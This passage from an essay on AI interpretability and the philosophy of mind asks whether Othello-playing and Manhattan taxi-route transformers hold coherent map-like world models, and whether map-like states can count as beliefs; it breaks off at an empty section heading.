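They also asked whether any compression method would have done as well. Truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, approximates the 192 directions by mixing a smaller number, k, of shared directions. With k = 80, it used about as many weights as their probe but was only 85% accurate. Reaching 99% took k = 120 and about one and a half times as many weights.

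This comparison unfairly favours their probe. Their table B has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so the probe can use 104 directions in the activations, not 80. They also trained it to classify squares, whereas the truncated version was only chosen to match the original weights as closely as possible. A low-rank probe trained to classify squares would be a fairer comparison.

To intervene, Lee and colleagues changed one square's contribution to B, for example from d4 bound to "mine" to d4 bound to "yours", and translated the difference back into a change in the activations. They tested this on 1,000 positions, sometimes changing several squares at once by adding up the changes. The network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the new board almost perfectly. But interventions with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, including on several squares at once, so these results don't favour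 bound symbols over a list. Lee and colleagues also tried every combination of ten strengths for each position, which makes a low error count easier to reach than with a fixed strength.

### A layout that resembles the board

The square vectors partly reflected the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues took the most similar vectors, as many as the square has neighbours on the board (eight for e4). About 60% of the squares found this way were true neighbours, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

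Across all 2,016 pairs of squares, the number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

To find out how much of this came from the network, they trained two more probes on artificial data. For the first, they labeled the squares at random, even if the resulting board was impossible. This probe's R² was only 0.03, so the probe's design does not produce the layout by itself. For the second, they used real positions but not the network's activations. They drew a random vector for each of the 192 pairings and encoded each position as the sum of the 64 that applied to it. The R² was 0.24, so correlations among squares in real games produce part of the layout. The difference between 0.24 and 0.54 is the best evidence so far that the network's activations reflect the geometry of the board.

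The probe trained on random vectors also undermines the argument from the factored probe's accuracy, more than Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Its data were a list of unrelated facts, in which "d4 is yours" and "e4 is yours" had no part in common, yet it read the positions with 99% accuracy. If its square vectors also had 52 numbers, as the comparison implies, then a compressed probe can succeed on a code without any reusable labels. It can do so because the correct label only has to score highest, which leaves room for some interference. The factored probe's accuracy is therefore hardly evidence that the network has bound symbols. The geometry is better evidence, but it supports a layout rather than binding.

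The layout also has limits, because the parts of a tensor product are not unique. Tilting the square vectors towards or away from each other leaves every score the same if M is adjusted to match. The angles between the vectors therefore depend partly on how the probe was trained, although this was also true of the two comparison probes.

The layout also disappears when the probe has enough dimensions. Lee and colleagues trained another version of the probe that splits each square into a row and a column, as the name "d4" does. When each row and each column had its own vector of eight numbers, the row vectors were nearly perpendicular, so neighbouring rows were no more alike than distant ones.

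Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's linear directions can be factored as tensor products of squares and labels. They do not claim that the network computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and labels, and they leave the relation between the factoring and the network's mechanisms for later work. Their method requires researchers to know in advance which structure to look for. In Shea's terms, they have found organization but have not tested for structural representation.

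### Tests for a map

If labels exclude each other, as markers in one cell of a diagram do, a square cannot be both "mine" and "yours". In the factored probe, the two labels are at opposite ends of one axis, so pushing a square towards both would cancel out and leave it occupied but assigned to neither player. This does not establish that the format is map-like, because the probe would show the same axis if the network kept three independent scores for each square, since softmax ignores whatever the scores have in common. Tensor products also allow contradictions, because the sum can include both d4 with "mine" and d4 with "yours". A better test would push d4 towards both labels using separate yes-or-no probes and then look at the predicted moves. If the network could hold both facts at once, it should predict the moves that require d4 to be mine as well as those that require it to be yours.

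Adding the "empty" direction removes a disc, but this may not show that "empty" has an explicit marker. That direction is nearly opposite to the signal that someone has played on the square, so adding one is almost the same as removing the other. The input also includes only squares on which someone has played, and a square that never appears counts as empty, much like a blank space on a map.

We can't tell from the factored probe whether an empty square is represented by a marker or a gap. If we subtract the vector for "empty" from all three label vectors in the two-square example, we get (2, 1) for "mine", (2, −1) for "yours" and (0, 0) for "empty". These vectors give the same probabilities when used to read the same table B, but "empty" is now a gap. Even a gap would be compatible with a list, as with Karvonen's erased chess pieces.

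Roles and fillers are independent if "yours" has the same vehicle on every square. As the random vectors show, a good fit with shared label vectors does not establish this. The four middle squares would allow a stronger test. They are never empty during a game, and they were outliers in the plots by Lee and colleagues. If the network has a reusable vehicle for "empty", researchers could try to bind it to d4, one of these squares. The network should then stop predicting captures that run through d4, because a gap breaks the line. Success would be evidence against a list of separately learned facts, but it would not distinguish bound symbols from a map with letters.

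Maps are also largely flat. Camp describes a map that shows the most common disease in each region by hue, its frequency by saturation and the reliability of the data by texture. This combination is layered, since the texture indicates how reliable the information about the disease's frequency is. But Camp argues that the layering comes from what the markers mean, not from nesting one representation inside another. The Othello board state also appears to be flat, with one label for each square. This is weak evidence that it is a map, since a list of simple sentences is just as flat and Othello doesn't require nesting. The probe of Lee and colleagues also has only a single layer of binding, so it could not have detected any nesting.

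Automatic updating is harder to apply, because discs in Othello never move. An edit to one square should instead update relations such as "d4 and e4 belong to the same player". No weighted sum of the two squares' states can compute this relation, for the same reason that linear probes failed to read black and white. If a linear probe could read the relation from some layer, the network would probably have stored it there as a separate item. Changing only d4 at that layer would then leave the item out of date, as can happen in a set of sentences. If the relation could be read only by comparing the two squares, it would change along with d4.

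The network stores some such items. For example, it has a separate direction for whether the latest move flipped a disc, and editing the disc's label doesn't necessarily change the value along that direction.

### Reading a line or applying a rule

When researchers edit the network's activations to change a square, the predicted moves change to match. The network could do this by reading a layout with a procedure that follows lines, like the one for the three-square strip, and that works the same way anywhere on the board. Or it could have learned many separate rules, such as "c1 is legal if c1 is empty, d2 is yours and e3 is mine". The three squares in this example lie on a diagonal, but such rules would work equally well if the squares had arbitrary names and no layout.

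*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* supports the second possibility. The researchers fitted short decision trees to the activity of single neurons, using the true board state and the latest move as input. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7).

For each square, they then chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to the first. Outside the middle sixteen squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where the first pattern made it legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where the second did. A single procedure for all lines would be unlikely to break down for one pattern and leave another on the same square almost intact.

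But the damage was usually partial. In about two thirds of the positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games also almost never predicts an illegal move, and nobody has shown that the rules identified so far are enough to produce that accuracy.

Local rules might explain the layout. If the same neurons read or change several squares in a line, training could make the vectors for those squares more alike. The layout would then be a by-product of the rules, and the network would not need to use it. This would also explain why the layout is stronger in the network than correlations among squares can account for, though no experiment has tested this explanation.

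### Experiments that could separate the formats

The geometry is evidence against a list of entirely unrelated facts, and the rule neurons are evidence against a network that finds its moves only by following lines on a map. Both findings are compatible with bound symbols, but mainly because that hypothesis rules out so little. The probe accuracies, parameter counts and interventions fit all three formats, so the experiments in the table would be more informative.

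| Experiment | List of unrelated facts | Map | Bound symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one pairing, such as "g7 is yours", out of the probe's training, then assemble it from the vectors for g7 and "yours" | The assembled vector fails | It works if the map reuses its markers | It works |
| Distort the layout of the square vectors but keep every square readable | No effect on legal moves | More illegal moves | No effect on legal moves |
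| Train a new network without any captures along one line, then test it on that line | Fails unless the network has learned separately which squares lie in line | Succeeds | Fails unless the network has learned separately which squares lie in line |

One version of Williams's test would distort the layout of the vectors for the squares. Researchers could train several networks with an added penalty that pulls these vectors towards either the geometry of the board or the correlations among squares. If the networks use the vectors as a map, a closer fit to the board's geometry should reduce illegal moves more than a closer fit to the correlations.

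For the experiment with a missing line, researchers would have to cut each training game short before the first position in which a capture on that line was possible. If they only deleted the games in which a player captures along it, the network might learn that such moves are forbidden. Suppose they cut the games this way for the diagonal from c1 to e3. The three squares would still occur in other captures, along rows, columns and other diagonals, so a network with a map could learn where each of them belongs. The squares would lie in a line on the map, and the network could apply the procedure it uses for other lines. A network with a separate rule for each pattern would have no rule for this one.

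## Incoherent maps and collections of local rules

Critics of the map interpretation suspect that a sequence model may have a patchwork of partial layouts and local rules rather than a single map. Such a patchwork might put a street in one place for drivers who come from the north and in another for drivers who come from the south, which a single map can't do. The parts could still agree often enough to look like one map when researchers average a probe's accuracy over ordinary inputs. If the parts contradict each other, it is unclear what the network believes, if it believes anything.

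### Same state, same continuations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took their tests for this from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states, and its rules fix which tokens can come next in each state and which state each token leads to. The positions and rules of Othello form one, and so do the intersections and streets of a city. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two states that really differ, some sequence of tokens is possible from one and impossible from the other. This sequence may be longer than one token, so checking only the next token can miss the difference.

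Two Othello strips with five squares, a1 to e1, illustrate the problem:

```
first:    Y  M  Y  .  .
second:   M  M  Y  .  .
```

On both strips the only legal move is d1, which captures the disc on c1. The turn then passes to the opponent, and the labels swap:

```
first:    M  Y  Y  Y  .
second:   Y  Y  Y  Y  .
```

On the first strip, the opponent can now play e1 and capture three discs. On the second, the opponent has no discs left and so no legal move. A network that confused the two original strips would always get the next move right and go wrong only on the move after it.

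Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and a column closes only when it is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of states, although it has no information about the board.

Their first test, compression, uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample continuations from the model after one sequence and check whether the model also allows them after the other. They count a token as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. The second test, distinction, uses two different states. Precision is the share of the model's differences between them that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces.

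### Taxi directions in Manhattan

To apply the tests to a literal map, the researchers generated routes through Manhattan on a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, others on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and others on random walks. Each sequence gave the starting point and destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" or "southeast".

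| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The 100% figures for valid turns are rounded, but errors were very rare. The model trained on the shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Yet when two routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, all three models often allowed different continuations after them.

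Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. Their algorithm kept the real intersections in place, used a real street wherever a direction matched one, and added a new street only when a route could not continue otherwise. The resulting map has streets labeled "northwest" that run east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one.

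In a further test, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. This model's training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of the test routes would have included a detour. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that included one.

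The random-walk model did much better, completing 74% of its routes when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random, even though the map with the impossible streets came from this model. The compression test is strict, because two sequences fail if the model rejects even one token in any of 30 sampled continuations. A model can therefore fail the test often and still navigate the city.

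The low scores of the other two models also partly reflect their training. The tests used routes from random walks, which were absent from these models' training data, and required the models to allow every possible turn, although training had rewarded only turns on short routes. But their failures under detours are still evidence against a coherent map, because someone with a street map can work out a new route after a wrong turn.

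Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on random games and another on human games. The first scored 98% for compression, 99% for precision and 100% for recall, and at least 96% of its games remained legal even with up to half of its moves replaced. The second scored 0% for compression, and at most 5% of its games remained legal with a tenth of its moves replaced. *From States to Dynamics* interprets this as a sign that the second network had probably memorized patterns in the sequences of moves. Most of the evidence that Othello networks use a board state comes from the network trained on random games.

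### Learning a new task about a familiar system

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned from what a network predicts to how it learns. If a network tracks the state of a system, a little further training on a quantity that depends on that state should let it generalize to other inputs. It should give similar answers for inputs that lead to similar states.

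In one experiment, they trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r the distance between them. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could infer it from the positions alone. The researchers therefore included two known forces from each test orbit in the further training.

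For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted the network's outputs. The five formulas were all different, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate heuristics for each task. It may instead have a good model of orbits and no model of forces, just as Johannes Kepler had beliefs about where the planets would be but no theory of gravity like Newton's. The researchers computed the orbits with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position over time without using forces. A network that had learned something like this would have to fit the forces from scratch, and the fit could easily differ from sample to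 sample.

Vafa and colleagues labeled each Othello board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network further on 100 labeled move sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards. A transformer that started with random weights instead scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning Othello had not helped. The Othello-trained network was also worse at separating two different boards when their legal moves were the same (0.46) than when they were not (0.63). The researchers infer that it generalizes based on which moves are legal rather than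 on the board itself.

But their paper also contains evidence against this conclusion. In another experiment, the networks had to learn which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started with random weights. It also did better at comparing the two halves of the board. These tasks depend on discs all over the board, including many with no effect on the next move.

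Random labels are also an odd way to test for a map. Two boards that differ by one disc are almost the same on a map, so a network that used a map would tend to give them the same answer, which the test counts as a failure to distinguish them. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more squares in common than other boards do, and the comparison doesn't show whether the network is responding to the shared moves or the shared squares.

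### Squares that do not matter yet

In the two five-square strips above, the disc on a1 does not affect the first move but determines whether the opponent can reply. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) investigated why a network trained only to predict the next move would represent such a square.

Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal into three parts. The direct part comes from the error on the next move, and it doesn't train the network to represent a1. The second part, which they call pre-caching, comes from errors on later moves. Attention lets later moves use the vectors computed for earlier ones, so these errors can train the network to record a1 in advance. The third part, circuit sharing, arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so whatever it learns about a1 from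 positions where the square matters carries over to positions where it doesn't.

To measure the three parts, they retrained an Othello network step by step and estimated how much each part had contributed to the final representation of each square. For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two were positive. Linear probes were less accurate for these squares than for the rest, especially in deeper layers.

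Rofin and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why networks have trouble telling apart boards with the same legal moves. They measured how well probes could read the squares, not how a network generalizes to new tasks, so the link to the experiments with random labels is an inference. The inference is plausible because the boards that networks confuse differ only in squares with a weaker training signal.

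The result also counts against the most extreme version of the patchwork view. Rules that served only to find the next move would not need to represent a1 on the first strip, while a diagram of the board would include it anyway. The network is in between, because it represents the squares that don't matter yet, but less reliably than those that do.

### Rules that update the board and rules that read it

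In 2024, student researchers Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues published the blog post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), they found that the Othello network encodes the board but seems to compute it with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron implements the rule that if someone has just played a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then b4, c4 and d4 are "yours". Another implements the rule that b4 is empty if it does not appear before a4 in the list of moves.

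The first rule is wrong if d4 is empty, because a4 then captures nothing along that row. Some rules also contradict each other. But many rules contribute to each square, and together they almost always produce the right board.

Mitchell compares a collection of rules for particular squares to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, and contrasts that system with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Both predict where the planets will be, but an orrery makes it much easier to answer other questions. By Mitchell's definition, a world model should also be abstract and not take too much work to use. The collection of rules does not meet this standard and would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

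However, these rules output the state of the board, so they describe how the network updates its board representation and are not an alternative to it. The neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by contrast, use the board state to find legal moves. The decision trees that describe these neurons worked about equally well whether their input was the true board or the board that probes decoded from the network's activations. When the researchers replaced the rule-like neurons with the trees, the network's predictions remained accurate, but removing the neurons made its performance drop sharply.

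When one square is changed in the activations that the probes read, the predicted moves change together, so the rules for finding moves must draw on a common board. If each rule kept its own record of the squares it needed, most of the predicted moves would stay the same. A map that surveyors compile from hundreds of separate measurements is still a map, even if some of the measurements conflict. Some of the network's mechanisms are also less local than these rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* mentions work by Maar (2025) on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit such rules.

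If the network combines local rules to work out what is on each square, its map should have more errors in unusual positions, where fewer rules apply or more of them conflict. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, though its most probable move is still almost always legal. Conflicting rules could explain this rise, but so could other kinds of error that build up over a long game.

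The same study examined how the network responds to illegal moves in its input, which it had never encountered in training. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it captures nothing, or because it would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish these cases from one another and from legal moves. A score based on the distance between the activation vectors for successive moves could also identify the illegal move in a random pair of one legal and one illegal move 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 76% for moves that capture nothing and 60% for moves to occupied squares. Whether a move captures anything depends on the colours of the discs, so the activations must reflect more than which squares players have used. The researchers did not test whether the network uses this information.

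### Two boards in one network

A network can also represent two boards at once without being incoherent, as one did when Chawla and colleagues mixed ordinary Othello with a variant that flips only the two outermost captured discs. The two games produce the same board until a move captures at least three discs in a row. After that, the same list of moves may still be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

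The more likely the games are to disagree about a square, the more the probe directions for that square differ (R² = 0.95 in the last layer). A few components in the network's fourth and fifth layers help determine which game's rules it applies. Without an intervention, moves legal only in ordinary Othello got 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Pushing the components one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%.

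The same method gave a different result for the variant in which captured discs disappear. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be possible in ordinary Othello at the tenth move. When a network trained on both games received a sequence that was legal in both, it settled on ordinary Othello early. Probes identified 99% of squares correctly for the ordinary board but only 67% for the variant's board. An intervention in the second layer raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%, so the network could still represent that board.

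The network therefore keeps two boards when both were often useful during training, and one when the other was almost never needed. The Manhattan models may depend on training in the same way. The random-walk model had often reached the same intersection by roundabout routes during training, and it handled detours much better than the models trained on short routes.

### Inconsistent beliefs about places

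People's beliefs about places aren't fully consistent either. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No map can show all three. Lewis thought he did have beliefs about the street, but that they were in fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he noticed the conflict, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

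Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), takes a belief state to be the set of possible situations compatible with what someone believes. If someone's beliefs contradict each other, no situation is compatible with all of them, so the set would be empty. Stalnaker therefore allows a person to have several belief states at once, each consistent. He uses the same idea to explain why people overlook consequences of their beliefs, which is a separate problem for the map account. Andy Egan argued in 2008 that this fragmentation can be useful. If perception sometimes gives us false beliefs automatically, we can limit the damage by keeping those beliefs apart from the rest.

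Psychologists have found similar inconsistencies in spatial memory. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported in 1978 that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California. Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is west of San Diego. In 1983, Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which streets meet. The estimates were too close to 90 degrees, so the angles of a triangle of streets added up to more than 180. A flat map can't contain such a triangle, but the residents obviously have beliefs about the streets. So the impossible streets in the reconstructed map of Manhattan do not by themselves show that the model lacks beliefs.

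However, Lewis's fragments were each consistent, and each could guide him in many situations. Nobody has shown this for the Manhattan models. The reconstruction algorithm put all the routes onto one map, so a model with three good maps for different situations would also have looked incoherent. Researchers could instead group the routes by starting point, destination or recent turns and draw a separate map for each group. If a handful of maps accounted for nearly all the routes, the model would be fragmented in something like Lewis's sense. If the number of maps kept growing as they added routes, each fragment would be little more than a memorized route.

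Lewis also corrected his beliefs when he noticed the conflict. The Manhattan models have fixed weights after training and no process for comparing their predictions after two different routes to the same corner. People often fail to notice such conflicts too, but someone with a distorted memory of Cambridge can usually find a way around a closed street. The model trained on the shortest routes usually couldn't, and that failure is a better reason to doubt that it has beliefs about Manhattan than the shape of its reconstructed map.

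Language models can compare pieces of information within a prompt, but their answers can still be inconsistent. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further statements the same way in only 21% of cases. This resembles Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, which varied with the occasion, though some of GPT-4's inconsistency could be random variation in its answers.

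The networks trained on two kinds of Othello have the most clearly separate fragments, with two consistent boards and a mechanism that helps select between them. But the boards don't contradict each other, because each is correct for one of the games.

A defender of the map account can accept fragmentation, since the account allows a thinker to have several maps. However, moving a marker on one map automatically updates only the relations within that map. A separate process has to keep the maps consistent with each other, as it would for a list of sentences, and it has more relations to maintain the more maps the thinker needs.

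## Whether a map-like state can be a belief that something is so

Suppose the Othello network has a coherent board state and uses it to predict legal moves. One could accept this and still deny that the network believes anything. People believe that something is so, and a map doesn't have the form of a "that" clause. The case for map-like beliefs runs as follows:

1. To believe that p is to be in a state that has the content p and plays the functional role of a belief.
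2. A board state represents each square correctly or incorrectly.
3. The conditions under which a representation is correct determine a proposition.
4. Nothing in the functional role of belief requires a sentence-like vehicle.
5. So a map-like state can be the belief that p.

A state's functional role consists of its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it does the right job in a computer. If beliefs are also defined by their role, the fourth premise is the natural starting point, and anyone who rejects it has to say which part of a belief's role only a sentence could fill. The conclusion allows map-like beliefs but leaves open whether the board state of an actual network is one.

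The second premise requires that a board state can be wrong, and a state can have effects without being capable of error. Millière and Buckner explain error by function. On their account, training selects inner states for the information they carry, and a state misrepresents when it fails at what training selected it for. They describe a test for cases where a language model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe reads the subject as plural, shift the activations towards "singular", and see whether the verb changes. In Othello, one could look for positions in which the network predicts an illegal move and a probe's reading of one square doesn't match the board. If changing the activations to correct that square stopped the network from predicting the illegal move, the network would have misrepresented the square, not just misapplied the rules.

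### Correctness, accuracy and truth

If propositions are sets of possible situations, the third premise is almost trivial. The part of the board state for d4 is correct in some situations and incorrect in others, and the proposition is the set of situations in which it is correct.

Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, argues for taking the contents of beliefs to be sets of situations by starting from what contents are for. We use them to explain what people do, as when we say that Bob ran across the room because he believed his stuffed dinosaur was on the other side. Such explanations require enough contents to tell beliefs apart, and the relations among the contents should also match the relations among the beliefs. There are plenty of ordinal numbers (first, second, third and so on), but the relations among them have nothing to do with the relations among beliefs. Sets of situations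 do better, because the situations in which two beliefs are both true are the overlap of their two sets, and the situations in which a belief is false are everything outside its set. Heck compares this with measuring temperature in real numbers, whose order matches the order from colder to hotter.

The same reasoning has led many philosophers to prefer structured propositions. Two beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations can lead to different behaviour. People's patterns of inference also depend on the parts of what they believe, as when they conclude that a is G from the beliefs that a is F and that all Fs are G. For the relations between contents to match these patterns, the contents need parts.

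On this view, the third premise is false as it stands. "d4 is yours" and "d4 is neither empty nor mine" are correct in the same positions, so correctness alone can't settle which of the two a network represents. That would have to be settled by something else in the network's state, such as a reusable vehicle for "yours" that the network binds to a vehicle for d4. A board state made of bound symbols has such a vehicle, but a map without reusable markers may not. Heck suggests more generally that the kind of content a state has is ultimately a question about the kind of representation it involves. If so, the third and fourth premises are less independent than they seem, because requiring structured contents can also mean requiring structured vehicles.

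A defender of map-like beliefs can reply that a belief need not have the same parts as the sentence that reports it. Air can be 20 degrees without containing a numeral, and a "that" clause could similarly pick out a state by the situations in which the state is correct. Both sentences about d4 would then report the same state equally well. This seems acceptable for a network that never treats the two sentences differently, but it is harder to accept for people, who can believe one of two equivalent sentences and doubt the other.

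Another objection is that accuracy comes in degrees and truth doesn't. The philosopher Tim Crane has used this contrast to argue that perceptual experience, which can be more or less accurate, does not have a proposition as its content. Maps also seem to be more or less accurate. A board state with 63 squares right and one wrong is a good map of the position, although the conjunction that describes all 64 squares is false. The second premise avoids this difficulty because it applies to each square separately. Each square is right or wrong, and the accuracy of the whole board is the share of squares that are right.

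The objection is more serious for the continuous layouts that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered from language models. Suppose a model's activations place Paris 200 kilometres too far east, at a point still in France. The model might represent the false proposition that Paris is at that exact point, or the true one that Paris is in France. To decide between them, we need to know how precisely the model represents the location, and we can't determine that from the activations alone. We might be able to determine it from how the model uses the location. If the model uses it only to name countries, an error of 200 kilometres within France makes no difference, and the proposition that Paris is in France is the better candidate.

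Sets of situations can also describe partial beliefs. Stalnaker discusses a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding what a doctor is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker would say that the child can rule out some but not all of the situations in which Daddy isn't a doctor. A rough map likewise rules out some wrong locations and leaves others open. So degrees of accuracy don't show that maps lack propositional content, though they make that content harder to specify.

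### Maps without concepts

Mammals navigate using cognitive maps, which give them information about where they and landmarks are. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that we should not understand these maps on the model of beliefs and desires. Beliefs and desires are conceptual states, but cognitive maps are probably non-conceptual, because their representational structure seems different. If this is right, and if the Othello network's board state resembles a cognitive map, the board state is probably not a belief either.

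Heck separates two claims that "non-conceptual" can cover. According to the "state view", someone can be in a state with a certain content without having the concepts needed to express it. For example, people can see a particular shade of colour they have no concept for. According to the "content view", perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. Heck points out that the colour example supports only the state view, which is compatible with perceptions and beliefs having the same kind of content.

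The state view does not undermine the third premise. The Othello network plausibly represents d4 as "yours" without having a concept of a player or of ownership, but it may still represent a proposition, which we can report using the word "yours". One might deny that the state is a belief because believers need concepts, but that would be an objection to the first premise, which mentions only content and role.

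An argument from structure, like Schwartz and Fresco's, is aimed at the stronger claim. It needs a step from "this vehicle has a different structure" to "this state has a different kind of content". Someone who thinks contents are sets of situations will reject that step, because a map and a paragraph can be correct in the same situations, while someone who thinks contents are structured has more reason to accept it. The argument from non-conceptual content therefore depends largely on the earlier choice between the two views of propositions.

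Mammals with rich mental lives may have beliefs in addition to their cognitive maps, so it makes sense to ask whether the maps count as beliefs too. In the Othello network, however, researchers have found no further states that draw on the board representation as beliefs draw on perception. The network uses the board representation directly to calculate its next move. If nothing that feeds directly into behaviour in this way can be a belief, the network has no beliefs, but the reason would be its simple organization rather than the map-like form of its states.

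### Losing one belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) present the best-known challenge to the fourth premise in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argue that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and behaviour.

They use "functionally discrete" to mean, first, that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needed many other beliefs about cars and refrigerators to acquire this one, but once he has them, he can gain or lose this one by itself.

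They also mean that one belief can be active while another, which would have led to the same result, is idle. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one Clouseau actually used, and that he may have used both.

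Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network that, they argue, violates these assumptions. Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answer for "cats have legs", which was not among the 16. Network B learned the same 16 propositions and one more.

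In a traditional model of memory, the extra proposition would be an extra item. But the weights of Networks A and B differ throughout, and no particular difference can be identified as the added proposition. Every weight helps to store many propositions, and every answer involves many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition caused a particular answer. They add that the networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that can be described in terms of units and weights. They do not claim that human memory works like this, but they argue that if it does, the existence of beliefs is in serious doubt.

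Propositional modularity requires separate states, but they need not be sentences. Ramsey and colleagues count networks of labeled nodes and links, and sets of rules, as satisfying it, along with models that store beliefs as sentence-like strings. So even if they are right about folk psychology, that does not refute the fourth premise as long as a map can provide states that are separate enough.

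### One map, many beliefs

On the map account, a person's beliefs don't need separate representations, because one map carries many of them. In a 1996 passage that Blumson quotes, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that one could cut a map into many different jigsaw puzzles, and no puzzle's pieces would be the most basic. In their words, there is "no natural minimum unit of truth-assessable representation". If so, it is a mistake to look for the part of the map that is the belief that the river is north of the mountain, and failing to find such a part doesn't show that the belief is missing.

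Lewis made a related suggestion in 1994, which Blumson also quotes. He held that mental representation is language-like to the extent that its parts represent parts of what the whole represents, and that beliefs are not language-like to the extent that they are a map by which we steer. Blumson objects that maps pass this test too. The lower half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere, which is part of what the whole map represents.

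Blumson also argues that a map can have natural units even though we can divide it in many ways. We can divide a sentence in more than one way too, and facts about its speakers can favour one division. Blumson uses Gareth Evans's example of a language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. A theory of this language could have one rule for each sentence or one for each of the 20 words. Both theories get all the meanings right, but the correct one matches the separate abilities of the speakers. If people who forget one name can no longer understand any of the ten sentences that contain it, the theory with 20 rules is correct. Likewise, the right units of a map are those that match the abilities its user can learn and lose separately.

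By this standard, maps can satisfy much of propositional modularity. One can erase the marker for the keys and leave the rest, as happened to Henry. One part of a map can also be active while another is idle, since a walker who wants to reach the river doesn't need to look at the oasis. But propositional modularity fails for relations. A person with a single map can't forget that the river is north of the mountain while remembering exactly where both are. A defender of the map account has to say either that folk psychology never required relations to be separable from locations or that it is wrong about relations.

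### What single-square interventions add

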